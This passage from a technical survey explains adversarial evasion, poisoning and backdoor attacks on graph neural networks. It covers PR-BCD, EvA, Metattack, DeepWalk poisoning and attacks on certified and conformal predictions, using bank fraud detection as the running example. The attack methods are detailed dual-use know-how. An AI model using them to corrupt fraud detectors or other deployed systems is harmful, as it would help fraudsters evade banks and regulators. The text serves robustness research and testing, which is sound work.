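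1. Draw b pairs at random and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Run the model, take a gradient step for these pairs only and project onto the budget.
3. Drop the pairs whose probability is zero. If more than half of the block is still non-zero, drop the lowest entries until half of the block is free.
4. Fill the free places with new random pairs and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, continue with smaller steps, and sample a real graph as in PGD.

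Memory now grows with b rather than with the square of the number of nodes. Most pairs in a large graph never enter the block, but the attack can work without finding the best flips if it finds enough good ones. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as well as PGD across a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though more rounds could partly make up for a small block. A greedy variant, GR-BCD, immediately flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023), which uses both attacks, notes that GR-BCD scales even further because its block can be smaller than the budget. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) builds on PR-BCD for attacks through training.

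The savings made it possible to test large graphs. On arXiv, a citation network of about 169,000 papers, Geisler and colleagues trained a model and ran 500 rounds of PR-BCD in less than two minutes. On Products, a network of 2.4 million products, changing roughly 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, about the level of an MLP. Attacks on single nodes ran on the network of 111 million papers with 11 GB of memory. With a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, these attacks changed the predictions of PPRGo, a GNN for very large graphs, for around 90% of the targets.

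PR-BCD was slightly stronger than Nettack on Cora ML for every architecture and budget. A comparison with SGA, which also uses a linear surrogate, suggests why. On arXiv, with a budget of a quarter of each target's degree, SGA flipped a GCN's predictions for 58% of the targets and PR-BCD flipped 92%. When the victim was a linear model of the kind SGA uses as its surrogate, SGA flipped 83% and PR-BCD flipped 91%. Much of the gap on the GCN therefore seems to come from SGA attacking a surrogate instead of the GCN itself. The rest may arise because SGA only considers edges within a small part of the graph.

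### Adding new nodes

All these attacks flip edges between existing nodes, which a fraudster may be unable to do, but opening new accounts is often easier. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds nodes, chooses their features and links them to existing nodes. The budget limits the number of new nodes and the links per new node. A gradient attack can choose the links by adding empty rows and columns to the adjacency matrix and optimising only those entries.

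An attacker who adds a node to a graph has to choose its features as well as its neighbours, which makes the search much larger. In the Cora citation graph, a new paper with five citations has about 1.2 quadrillion possible sets of neighbours, and each of its 1,433 yes-or-no word features doubles the number of options. In a text-attributed graph, the attacker also has to write plausible text for the node.

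An attacker can link one new node to many targets, but a GCN gives a node less weight in each neighbour's sum as its number of links grows. Going from 1 link to 99 reduces the new node's weight at each target to about a seventh. The attacker can compensate with more extreme features only if the system accepts them. A model that is robust to edge flips may still be vulnerable to injection, because the new nodes bring in features that no existing node has.

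### The choice of loss

A global attacker wants to reduce accuracy, but accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, so it has no useful gradient. Gradient attacks instead maximise a smooth substitute. Early attacks used the training loss, cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. However, cross-entropy directs an attacker to the wrong nodes.

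An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can waste edge flips on nodes that are already misclassified. Suppose there are two classes and one flip left. The attacker can lower the predicted probability of the true class from 0.05 to 0.01 for a misclassified node, or from 0.60 to 0.45 for a correctly classified one. The first option raises cross-entropy by 1.61 but produces no new error. The second produces a new error but raises cross-entropy by only 0.29, so the attack takes the first. When Geisler and colleagues attacked Pubmed with a budget of 1% of the edges, they found that the cross-entropy attack spent much of its budget on nodes that were already misclassified. On large graphs, they often saw the loss rise while accuracy stayed the same.

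The tanh margin avoids this:

$$\ell = \tanh\Big(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\Big)$$

where z_c is the model's raw score for class c and y is the correct class. The function is steepest at the decision boundary and nearly flat far from it. In the example, the useless flip now gains about 0.005 and the useful one 0.58.

Geisler and colleagues also tried computing cross-entropy over only the correctly classified nodes. This masked loss lowered accuracy twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy with a greedy attack on Pubmed, but it hardly helped with PGD. A node drops out of the masked loss as soon as it is misclassified, so the projection can reduce the probabilities of the flips that caused the error, and the node may be classified correctly again. With the tanh margin, the attacker still gains from pushing a node slightly past the decision boundary, which keeps such nodes misclassified.

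The Carlini-Wagner loss, which many researchers adopted from work on images, ignores misclassified nodes but gives confident and uncertain correct predictions the same weight. In the worst case, the attack uses its whole budget on confidently classified nodes without changing any prediction. Geisler and colleagues prove that a greedy attacker who ignores misclassified nodes and starts with those closest to the decision boundary does the most damage possible. The proof assumes that attacks on different nodes don't interact and that the budget needed to change a node's prediction depends only on its margin. Neither assumption is exactly true in a graph, where one edge can affect many nodes.

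### Evolutionary search

*EvA* presents an attack of the same name that uses no gradients. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of candidate solutions and improves it by selection, recombination and random change. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) had already used a genetic algorithm in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. Theirs measured success by the model's loss and mutated candidates by moving one end of an edge, but gradient attacks soon outperformed it.

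In EvA, a candidate is a list of node pairs to flip, with as many pairs as the budget allows. The population usually contains 1,024 lists, which start out random except that each pair must include at least one node under attack. A list's fitness is the model's accuracy on the attacked nodes after those flips, and lower is better. The algorithm keeps the best lists and produces each new one from two parents. To choose a parent, it draws two lists at random and takes the fitter one. Crossover then combines pieces of both parents. For example, the lists (a, b, c, d) and (e, f, g, h), cut in the middle, could produce (a, b, g, h). The experiments used 30 cuts per crossover.

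Mutation replaces each entry with a probability of 1%. EvA's targeted mutation requires one end of the new edge to be an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly, because a uniform mutation could insert any pair in the graph, and most pairs have no effect on the attacked nodes. The other end can be any node, including one that the attack has already flipped, since such a node can still cause the model to misclassify its neighbours. The algorithm usually runs for 500 rounds.

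On Cora ML with a budget of 5%, a reimplementation of the 2018 algorithm left a GCN with an accuracy of 78.9%. Adding only the better mutation reduced this to 72.5%, using only accuracy as the fitness reduced it to 54.0%, and doing both reduced it to 53.0%. Most of the improvement thus came from using accuracy, the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, as the fitness. The search method also matters. EvA with the tanh margin was almost as strong as EvA with accuracy, and both were far stronger than PR-BCD, which also uses the tanh margin. *EvA* suggests that PR-BCD gets stuck in solutions that no small step improves.

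The main experiments are inductive. Training, validation and test nodes each make up 10% of the graph, most of the other nodes serve as unlabelled data, and the results are averages over five random splits. In a transductive evasion test, a model has seen the whole clean graph during training and could become perfectly robust by memorising it and ignoring later changes. Such a result would be little evidence of how robust a system is when it has to score new accounts.

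The budget is a percentage of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, not of all edges. In Cora ML, 281 test nodes would touch roughly 1,500 of the 7,981 edges, so a 5% budget would allow about 75 edge flips. The table shows the percentage accuracy of an ordinary GCN after each attack.

| Network | Attack | 1% budget | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora ML | PR-BCD | 76.4 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 47.2 |
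| Cora ML | EvA | 74.8 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 35.4 |
| Citeseer | PR-BCD | 87.4 | 81.0 | 74.3 | 67.6 |
| Citeseer | EvA | 86.7 | 72.7 | 58.3 | 44.3 |
| Pubmed | PR-BCD | 75.0 | 64.2 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Pubmed | EvA | 72.6 | 56.2 | 42.9 | 39.1 |

The GCN's clean accuracy on Cora ML was 81.1%. At a budget of 5%, EvA caused about 79 new errors among the 281 test nodes, or roughly one per flip, while PR-BCD caused about 41. *EvA* reports an average additional drop in accuracy of about 11% over the best earlier attack. The advantage depends heavily on the budget. On Cora ML, it was 1.6 percentage points at a budget of 1% and 16.5 points at 10%. The gap can narrow again at very large budgets, as it did on Pubmed, because the weaker attack also does great damage.

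Architecture also affected accuracy under attack. With a budget of 10% on Cora ML, a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was 49.6% accurate under PR-BCD but only 15.3% accurate under EvA. On two networks of Amazon products, EvA reduced accuracy by only about 1 to 5 points more than PR-BCD. At a budget of about 5%, EvA pushed many models below the accuracy of an MLP. A model with the Soft Median, which gives less weight to neighbours far from the median, stayed above the MLP's accuracy until a budget of about 20%.

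EvA also beat PR-BCD on models trained on attacked graphs. On Cora ML, a GCN trained against PR-BCD had 64.1% accuracy under a PR-BCD attack with a 10% budget, compared with 58.5% for a GCN without such training. EvA reduced the first model's accuracy to 49.1%. A developer who tested that model only with the attack used in training would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by at least 15 points.

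EvA did not outperform PR-BCD in every test. In the transductive version of the Cora ML test, with a budget of 20%, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy to 56.1% and EvA reduced it to 57.4%, a difference well within the variation between splits. Both attacks also have local versions, which cannot increase any node's degree by more than half. On Pubmed with the same budget, the local version of PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy to 54.1%, while the local version of EvA reduced it only to 60.5%. An evolutionary search can also get stuck, especially when it has to repair most of its candidates to satisfy an extra constraint.

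Attacks on a single node need a different fitness function, because accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1 and the search can't use it to measure progress. EvA uses the tanh margin instead. PR-BCD was better with one flip, and EvA was better with two or more. With up to ten flips per target on Cora ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

### Computing effort

With the usual settings, EvA runs 500 rounds of 1,024 candidates each, so it evaluates about half a million altered graphs. PR-BCD took 600 gradient steps in the same experiments. Their running times differ much less than these counts, because EvA combines many altered graphs into one large graph, as disconnected parts, and evaluates them in a single run. It stores only the flips, so its memory use grows with the budget times the population. On Pubmed, the two attacks performed comparably when both had less than a minute. With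 more time or memory, EvA improved, while PR-BCD stayed nearly the same even when its block grew from 500 pairs to 4 million. All experiments ran on a single H100, a data-centre GPU.

On the arXiv graph, the search space was too large for plain EvA to explore well. At a budget of 1%, it reduced a GCN's accuracy to 66.9%, slightly less damage than PR-BCD, which reduced it to 66.3%. *EvA* then divided the test nodes into 98 groups of about 500 and attacked them in sequence, starting each attack from the graph altered by the previous one. At a budget of 5%, this lowered the GCN's accuracy under EvA from 65.2% to 51.6%. Dividing the nodes rules out many combinations of flips, but the search explores the remaining ones much better. It also made PR-BCD considerably stronger, though still weaker than EvA.

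Another test on arXiv restricted the attacker to 1,000 random nodes, like a fraudster who buys 1,000 accounts, and targeted 1,500 others. With a budget of 1%, PR-BCD reduced accuracy to 64.9% and EvA to 59.3%. At 5%, the results were nearly equal, at 54.7% and 53.9%.

EvA needs only the model's predictions and the true labels, so it counts as a black-box attack. But a bank would probably notice half a million test queries from a stranger, and *EvA* acknowledges that this many may be unrealistic. A developer testing their own model only needs enough computing time to run them.

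### Attacks on certificates and prediction sets

EvA can also attack the safeguards around a model, because the fitness can be any quantity that responds to small changes in the graph. Its attack on certified predictions left the model's accuracy unchanged. The attack targeted a certificate based on randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many random variations of the graph and takes the majority class. If the majority is large enough, a proof shows that no change up to a stated size can overturn it. In the experiment on Cora ML, the variations dropped each existing edge with a probability of 40% and added each absent edge with 0.1%. The certificate covered up to three deletions.

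EvA searched for edge flips that pushed the majority below the required threshold for as many nodes as possible. With a budget of 5%, the share of nodes with correct and certified predictions fell below the accuracy of an MLP. To save time, the search reused its random variations and redrew only the flipped edges, but the final measurement followed the full procedure. The proof still holds for changes around whatever graph the operator has, but the attack leaves the operator with a graph around which the proof covers fewer nodes.

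Another experiment attacked conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method uses calibration nodes, whose labels are known but were not used in training. It records the score that the model gave to the correct class of each calibration node, then sets a threshold that about 90% of these scores reach. For a new node, the set contains every class whose score reaches the threshold. The set has one class when the prediction is confident and more when it is uncertain. The guarantee requires that calibration and test nodes are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities.

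An attacker can change edges so that the test nodes differ from the calibration nodes. An edge flip may alter the scores of both groups, and therefore the threshold, so its effect is hard to calculate with a gradient. EvA measured coverage, which is how often the prediction sets contained the correct class, and searched for flips that lowered it. On Cora ML, coverage dropped quickly for a GCN as the edge-flip budget grew, and more slowly for a model trained on attacked graphs. EvA could also enlarge the sets, which makes them less useful. A fraud detector that returns both "legitimate" and "fraudulent" for every account has perfect coverage but doesn't identify which accounts are fraudulent.

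### Reporting the search

A GCN on Cora ML had an accuracy of 66.5% under PR-BCD at a budget of 5%, which would have looked reasonably robust, but EvA reduced the same model's accuracy to 53.0%. A robustness score therefore needs a description of the search that produced it, not just the name of the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PR-BCD on arXiv with a block of 1 million edges for 200 rounds, then fixed the best block for another 50. *EvA* usually ran it with a block of 500,000 for 500 rounds and 100 more without replacement. A useful report would state these settings along with the loss, the number of random restarts, the running time and whether the attacker had access to the model itself.

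An attack experiment should also show how the score changes with additional effort. If doubling the number of rounds still lowers accuracy, the search has not finished and the reported accuracy is too high. A stable score does not guarantee that the attack has found the most damaging graph. On Pubmed, PR-BCD had levelled off while EvA kept finding graphs that lowered accuracy further. A tester can reduce this risk by running several attacks that fail for different reasons. They can also add the most damaging graph from PR-BCD to EvA's starting population. EvA keeps its fittest candidates, so the combined search should do at least as well as PR-BCD alone.

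## Experiments that corrupt the training graph

If a bank retrains its fraud detector every month on its customers' payments, fraudsters among those customers can poison the model by making misleading payments before training starts. The experiments below mostly change edges, but an attacker can also poison the facts in a knowledge graph or the text from which a language model computes node features.

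### Two nested problems

For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues write the attacker's problem from the threat model as

$$\max_{\hat{A} \in \Phi(A)} \; \ell_{attack}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{A}, X),\, y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \ell_{train}\big(f_\theta(\hat{A}, X),\, y\big)$$

The attacker picks an altered adjacency matrix Â from the permitted set Φ(A). The operator then trains on Â to get the weights θ*. The attacker's score, ℓ_attack, is high if the trained model makes many errors. Because the model uses Â in both training and prediction, a false edge can do harm by changing the weights and by changing the neighbourhoods that the model averages during prediction.

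The model must be retrained on each candidate graph. At one second per run, testing each of Cora's 3.7 million possible edge flips once would take about 43 days, and that would be enough to choose only the first flip.

The attacker also doesn't know the labels of the test nodes, so can't calculate the score directly. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, tried two substitutes. One is the error on the labelled training nodes, since a model that fits even those badly will probably do badly elsewhere. The other is the error on the unlabelled nodes, measured against labels guessed by a model trained on the original graph. Attacks using the second substitute did more damage in most of their tests.

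### Reusing an attack on a trained model

An attacker can approximate the nested problem with little computation by ignoring the inner part. The attacker trains a model on the original graph, runs an evasion attack such as PGD against it, and gives the altered graph to the operator, who trains a new model on it. This works on any graph for which an evasion attack is feasible. Mujkanovic and colleagues used this method to poison the arXiv network and to carry out all their poisoning attacks on single nodes.

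The weakness is that the new model has different weights from the one under attack. It was also trained on the false edges, so it may have learned to rely less on whatever they distort.

### Differentiating through the training steps

The alternative is to calculate how each edge affects the trained weights. Gradient descent is a sequence of small steps,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \, \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell_{train}\big(f_{\theta_t}(\hat{A}, X),\, y\big)$$

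where α is the step size. Each step depends on Â, so the weights after T steps are a function of Â that the attacker can differentiate. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\,\ell_{attack}}{d\hat{A}} = \frac{\partial \ell_{attack}}{\partial \hat{A}} + \frac{\partial \ell_{attack}}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{d\theta_T}{d\hat{A}}$$

The term before the plus sign is the gradient that an evasion attack uses, and the rest measures the effect through the weights. The whole expression is called a meta-gradient, and computing it by working backwards through all the training steps is called unrolling.

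Metattack, the method of Zügner and Günnemann, uses the meta-gradient in a greedy search:

1. Train a surrogate model on the original graph and guess the labels of the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start from new random weights and train the surrogate on the current graph, usually for 100 steps.
3. Compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes, and reverse its sign for pairs that already have an edge.
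4. Flip the permitted pair with the highest value and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The surrogate is the simplified GCN from Nettack. A budget of 5% of the edges of Cora ML is 399 flips, so the attack trains the surrogate about 400 times. It also has to keep every training step in memory. A less demanding version sums ordinary gradients over the course of training instead of backpropagating through it. When both versions used the error on the training nodes, a GCN on Cora ML misclassified 21.8% of nodes under the less demanding version and 22.0% under the original.

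In the main experiments, the attacker knew the graph, the features and the labels of the 10% of nodes used for training, but not the victim model. The attack could not isolate any node or noticeably change the degree distribution. The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that the victim misclassified after training on a graph with 5% of its edges changed. DICE is a baseline that uses all the true labels to randomly remove edges within classes and add edges between classes. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs with two classes and no node features.

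| Network | Victim | Original graph | DICE | Metattack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora ML | GCN | 16.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Cora ML | DeepWalk | 20.3 | 22.8 | 28.1 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 28.5 | 28.9 | 34.6 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 34.8 | 39.1 | 34.6 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 6.4 | 11.2 | 22.5 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 5.3 | 10.2 | 59.0 |

Metattack lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora ML by about eight points, while DICE lowered it by less than two. Connecting nodes of different classes therefore explains only a small part of the damage. On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN was less accurate than a classifier that ignored the graph. Metattack also transferred to DeepWalk, which works quite differently from the surrogate, but not reliably. On PolBlogs, it made DeepWalk less accurate than random guessing. On Citeseer, it had no effect on DeepWalk, although the cruder DICE did.

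In another experiment, Zügner and Günnemann separated the damage to the weights from the damage to the graph. They changed 25% of the edges of Cora ML, then trained one GCN on the original graph and another on the altered one. The GCN trained on the original graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one, so an evasion test would have found a loss of two points. The GCN trained on the altered graph was less than 50% accurate on that graph and only 52% accurate on the original. A bank that found and deleted the false payments would therefore still have a bad model until it retrained.

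Metattack never reverses a flip. Meta-PGD, introduced by Mujkanovic and colleagues, applies projected gradient descent to the meta-gradient and can revise its early choices. In each round, it trains a model on the graph with fractional edges, differentiates through that training, and updates the flip probabilities as in PGD. The search sometimes stalled when all probabilities started at zero, so the researchers also started it from a perturbation found against a different model.

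Meta-PGD was slightly stronger than Metattack overall, though not against every model. Unrolling almost always beat reusing an evasion attack. However, Metattack fell behind the reused evasion attacks when the unrolled training used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, whereas it was among the strongest attacks with plain gradient descent. A robustness report should therefore also state the optimiser.

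### Random seeds

The random seed determines a model's initial weights and the other random choices in training. Two runs with different seeds may reach the same accuracy with different weights, and an attack computed on one may exploit weaknesses the other doesn't have.

Mujkanovic and colleagues reused evasion attacks as poisoning attacks and found that they did more damage when the victim trained with the same random seed as the model used to compute them. The difference was particularly large for ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned-up copy of the graph during training. Some perturbations worked on ProGNN only with the original seed, so a tester who saw them fail with a new seed might have concluded that ProGNN was robust.

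They removed much of the dependence on the seed by training several models on the clean graph with different seeds and letting PGD attack a randomly chosen one at each step, so that the perturbation had to work against all of them. Inside an unrolled attack, keeping the seed fixed can help instead. They did this from one round to the next for a defence that randomly blanks out node features during training, because otherwise the noise hid the effect of the edges.

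The final measurement needs several fresh seeds. Zügner and Günnemann repeated each attack on five splits of the data and trained every victim model ten times per attack. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the GCN on Cora ML was ±1.0 points after Metattack, compared with ±0.3 on the original graph. A one-point difference between two attacks in a single training run is therefore too small to rank them.

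### Poisoning node embeddings

Unrolling doesn't work for DeepWalk because its training data are random walks, and sampling a walk isn't differentiable. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) found a way to estimate the effect of an edge flip without sampling walks or retraining.

They start from a known result that DeepWalk is equivalent to compressing a certain matrix, which records how often pairs of nodes occur close together on the walks. The compression keeps the K largest singular values of the matrix, which are the strengths of its main patterns, and drops the rest. If σ_p is the p-th largest, the loss of the best possible embedding is

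$$\mathcal{L} = \sqrt{\sum_{p > K} \sigma_p^2}$$

The inner problem is gone, since this formula already gives the loss after optimal training. The attacker only needs to know how a flip changes the singular values. Up to a logarithm that the attack leaves out, these are closely related to the numbers λ that solve Au = λDu, where A is the adjacency matrix, D holds the node degrees and each solution has its own vector u. If the attacker flips the edge between nodes i and j, λ changes by approximately

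$$\Delta\lambda = \pm\big(2\,u_i u_j - \lambda\,(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\big)$$

with plus for an added edge and minus for a removed one. For example, let λ be 0.9. If u_i and u_j are both 0.1, a new edge changes λ by 0.002. If they are 0.1 and −0.1, which usually means that the nodes belong to different parts of the network, the change is −0.038. The attacker solves the equation once for the original graph, and each candidate flip then takes a few multiplications.

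The estimate proved accurate. Bojchevski and Günnemann calculated the true loss for 20,000 random flips on Cora, using 32-dimensional embeddings. The estimate's correlation with the true loss was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for a more direct gradient method.

The attack scores 20,000 random node pairs as candidates for new edges. It also scores nearly all existing edges for removal, setting one aside per node so that no node loses its last connection. It then flips the f best candidates, and DeepWalk is trained from scratch on the resulting graph. On PolBlogs, adding 6% more edges reduced node classification performance by more than 23%. The effect was smaller on Cora, where the attack did at most about 5% more damage than the strongest simple baseline.

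A targeted version of the attack focused on one node at a time, with a budget of the node's degree plus three. It caused 77.89% of the nodes in Cora to be misclassified, compared with 33.64% for random flips with the same budget. With a budget this large, the correct label of a node with few edges may change too.

For link prediction, the attacker tried to make 10% of the real edges look unlikely and three times as many absent edges look likely, without changing any of these pairs. Average precision, which is high when real edges rank above absent ones, fell by almost 10% when the attacker flipped about 12.5% of the edges in Cora.

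The same altered graphs also harmed other methods. The table shows the change in F1 score (a measure of classification quality), in percent, after removing edges chosen for their effect on DeepWalk.

| Network | Edges removed | DeepWalk | node2vec | Label propagation | GCN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 250 (3.1%) | −3.97 | −2.04 | −5.78 | −3.34 |
| Cora | 500 (6.3%) | −4.71 | −3.48 | −8.95 | −2.33 |
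| Citeseer | 250 (6.8%) | −5.73 | −6.45 | −4.99 | −2.21 |
| Citeseer | 500 (13.6%) | −11.47 | −10.24 | −6.27 | −8.61 |

Removing the 500 most central edges of Citeseer instead reduced node2vec's performance by only about 1%, so the choice of edges matters. The GCN's performance on Cora fell less with 500 edges removed than with 250, which suggests that much of the smaller drops is random variation. It is safer to conclude that the attack transfers than to estimate the size of its effect.

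### Contrastive models

Contrastive learning trains a GNN without labels. It makes two random variations of the graph, for instance by dropping some edges and hiding some features, and computes a vector for every node in each. Let z_i and z'_i be the two vectors of node i, and s a measure of similarity. The loss for node i is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s(z_i, z'_i)/\tau}}{e^{s(z_i, z'_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i}\big(e^{s(z_i, z_j)/\tau} + e^{s(z_i, z'_j)/\tau}\big)}$$

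where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar vectors. The loss is low if the two vectors of a node resemble each other and differ from those of all other nodes. Since the model practises on incomplete graphs, many researchers expected it to withstand attacks better than other models.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*, point out that the evidence for this came mostly from attacks that need labels. Their attack, CLGA, uses the contrastive loss as ℓ_attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the edges of both variations and flips the edges with the largest gradients in the right direction. The random variations offer limited protection. If each variation drops each edge with a probability of 30%, a false edge survives in at least one of the two 91%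 of the time.

On three benchmark networks, CLGA degraded node classification and link prediction more than earlier attacks that don't use labels, and about as much as some that do. The altered graphs also worsened the performance of GCN and DeepWalk. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which accounts the bank has marked as fraudulent, or even what the bank will use the vectors for.

Evasion tests also cast doubt on the expected robustness. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* trains an encoder and then a linear classifier on its vectors, and attacks the two together with full knowledge of both. The results call into question the benefits claimed for many of these methods. In *Local-Global Defense against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Graphs*, Jin, Feng and colleagues report that a PGD attack with a perturbation rate of 0.3 on Cora reduced the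 accuracy of GraphCL, a contrastive model, from 81.2% to 68.2%, while an ordinary GCN fell from 80.5% to 72.7%. Although they write the attack as a two-level problem, it is formally an evasion attack because the inner level trains on the clean graph. The figures therefore give little evidence of what happens when the encoder learns from the altered graph.

### Backdoors

An operator is likely to notice a poisoning attack that ruins overall accuracy, because accuracy will drop on any correctly labelled validation set. In a backdoor attack, the attacker avoids this by planting a pattern, called a trigger, in the training graph so that the model errs only where the trigger is present.

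For example, a fraud ring opens several groups of four accounts. The accounts in each group pay one another in the same unusual sequence, and each group also pays one ordinary-looking account. None of these accounts does anything illegal, so the bank correctly labels them legitimate. The retrained model may learn that an account paid by such a group is legitimate. Months later, the ring sets up the same pattern of payments around an account it uses for fraud.

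In the notation of the two-level problem, the attacker looks for an altered graph Ĝ that minimises

$$\sum_{u \in V_b} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G} \oplus g_u)_u,\, c\big) \;+\; \sum_{u \in V_t} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})_u,\, y_u\big)$$

where θ* are the weights after training on Ĝ and ℓ is an ordinary classification loss. Ĝ ⊕ g_u is the graph with the trigger attached to node u, and c is the class that the attacker wants, here "legitimate". The first sum is small if the trigger works on the nodes in V_b. The second is small if the model remains accurate on ordinary test nodes, so high clean accuracy is part of the attacker's goal and no evidence against a backdoor.

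A backdoor test needs a comparison with a model trained on clean data, because the trigger, four legitimate accounts attached to a fraudulent one, can also fool a clean model. Suppose a clean model detects 900 of 1,000 fraudulent accounts without the trigger and 850 with it, while a poisoned model detects 895 without it and 100 with it. The backdoor accounts for the difference between 850 and 100, and the clean model's drop from 900 to 850 is ordinary evasion.

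Detection is difficult partly because triggers are rare. If 50 out of a million accounts carry one, a detector that finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 48 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. The operator can plant triggers in a copy of the training data and count how many the detector finds, but the result applies only to triggers of that kind, and an attacker who knows the detector can design a different kind.

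### What the attacker has to be able to do

These experiments give operators good reason to worry about retraining on data that outsiders can write to. Changing a few per cent of the edges did serious damage, often without the attacker knowing the victim model. The false edges were also hard to recognise. Zügner and Günnemann compared the edges that Metattack inserted with the original ones by node degree, centrality and how far apart the nodes had been, and found no clear distinction. Bojchevski and Günnemann came to a similar conclusion about degree and centrality for their attack on DeepWalk.

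However, the attackers in these experiments usually saw the whole graph, which gave them more access than most outsiders would have. When Metattack saw only 30% of the nodes and could make changes equal to 10% of the edges, the GCN's error rate on Cora ML rose from 16.6% to 21.2%, a smaller rise than with full knowledge and half the budget. On Citeseer it rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%. A bank's customers, for example, see far less than 30% of its payments.

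The attackers could also change edges between nodes they didn't control. Bojchevski and Günnemann put a random 10%, 25% or 50% of the nodes off limits. The damage shrank with each step, but some remained even at 50%, when the attacker still controlled half the network. Outsiders often can't remove edges either. About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora ML were additions, so being unable to delete edges might not hinder it much, but the transfer results for DeepWalk come only from deletions.

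Adding fake accounts requires less access. Jin and colleagues describe NIPA, which uses reinforcement learning to link fake nodes to the graph one edge at a time while keeping the graph statistically similar to the original. But NIPA also chooses the fake nodes' labels. A fraudster can do that on a platform where users describe themselves. A bank assigns its own labels, so a fraudster can only influence them by behaving well for a while.

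A percentage budget also allows far more changes in a large network. Five per cent of the edges is 399 citations in Cora ML and five million payments in a network of 100 million. Targeted attacks and backdoors are the more realistic threat at that scale, since the effort they take depends on the neighbourhood of a few accounts rather than the size of the graph. Finally, the attacks of Zügner and Günnemann, and of Bojchevski and Günnemann, alter a fixed snapshot on which the victim then trains. A real attacker has to act before the training date while other customers keep adding payments, which may dilute the attack. But if the bank retrains every month, the attacker can watch the results and try again.

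## Poisoning experiments on knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts such as (Paris, capital of, France) as triples of subject, relation and object. Each fact is an edge from the subject entity to the object entity, labelled with the relation. Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, so an absent fact may be true or false, and embedding models predict which absent facts are true. *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022) gives the example of a financial regulator that uses such a model to find hidden affiliations between account owners. A money launderer would want one of those affiliations to stay hidden.

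These models predict from stored vectors alone. Bhardwaj points out that changing the graph after training therefore does not affect their scores, so evasion attacks make little sense. All the experiments below instead poison the training graph by adding or deleting facts.

### Scoring and ranking facts

DistMult and TransE have two of the simplest scoring functions. If s, r and o are the vectors of the subject, relation and object, the scores are

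$$f_{\text{DistMult}}(s,r,o) = \sum_{i} s_i\, r_i\, o_i \qquad\qquad f_{\text{TransE}}(s,r,o) = -\lVert s + r - o \rVert$$

DistMult scores a fact by multiplying the subject, relation and object vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. TransE adds the relation vector to the subject vector, and the score is the negative of the distance between the result and the object vector. Training also requires false facts, which are made by replacing the subject or object of a true fact with another entity.

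Suppose an investigator wants to know whom Mara works with. Mara has the vector (1, 2), "works with" has (1, 0.5), and the candidates are Ivo (2, 1), Tom (1, 1) and Lena (0.5, 1). DistMult multiplies Mara's vector by the relation's to get (1, 1), so Ivo's score is 2 + 1 = 3. TransE adds the two vectors to get (2, 2.5), which is 1.5 away from Ivo's. Both models rank the candidates in the same order here, though in practice they would learn different vectors.

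| Candidate | DistMult | TransE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ivo | 3.0 | −1.50 |
| Tom | 2.0 | −1.80 |
| Lena | 1.5 | −2.12 |

To test a model, researchers hold back some true facts. They replace the object of each one with every entity in the graph, sort the results by score and record the rank of the correct object. Then they do the same for the subject. The ranking leaves out other candidates that would form facts already known to be true. Two common summaries of the ranks over a set T of test facts are the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and Hits@k:

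$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}(t)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Hits@}k = \frac{|\{t \in T : \mathrm{rank}(t) \le k\}|}{|T|}$$

If three facts have ranks 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is 0.53, Hits@1 is 33% and Hits@10 is 100%. MRR mainly reflects the top of the list. A drop from first to second place lowers a fact's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a drop from tenth to thousandth lowers it by less than 0.1. An MRR of about 0.5 can mean that every fact is in second place, in which case Hits@1 is 0%, or that half are still first and the rest are far down the list, in which case Hits@1 is 50%.

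### Pushing an entity's vector

The gradient attacks used on ordinary graphs are hard to apply to knowledge graphs. FB15k-237, a common benchmark, has 14,505 entities and 237 relations, so an attack that stores a number for every possible fact would need to store about 50 billion numbers. Bhardwaj adds that embedding models look up each entity's vector in a table, which leaves no direct way to differentiate a score with respect to the graph.

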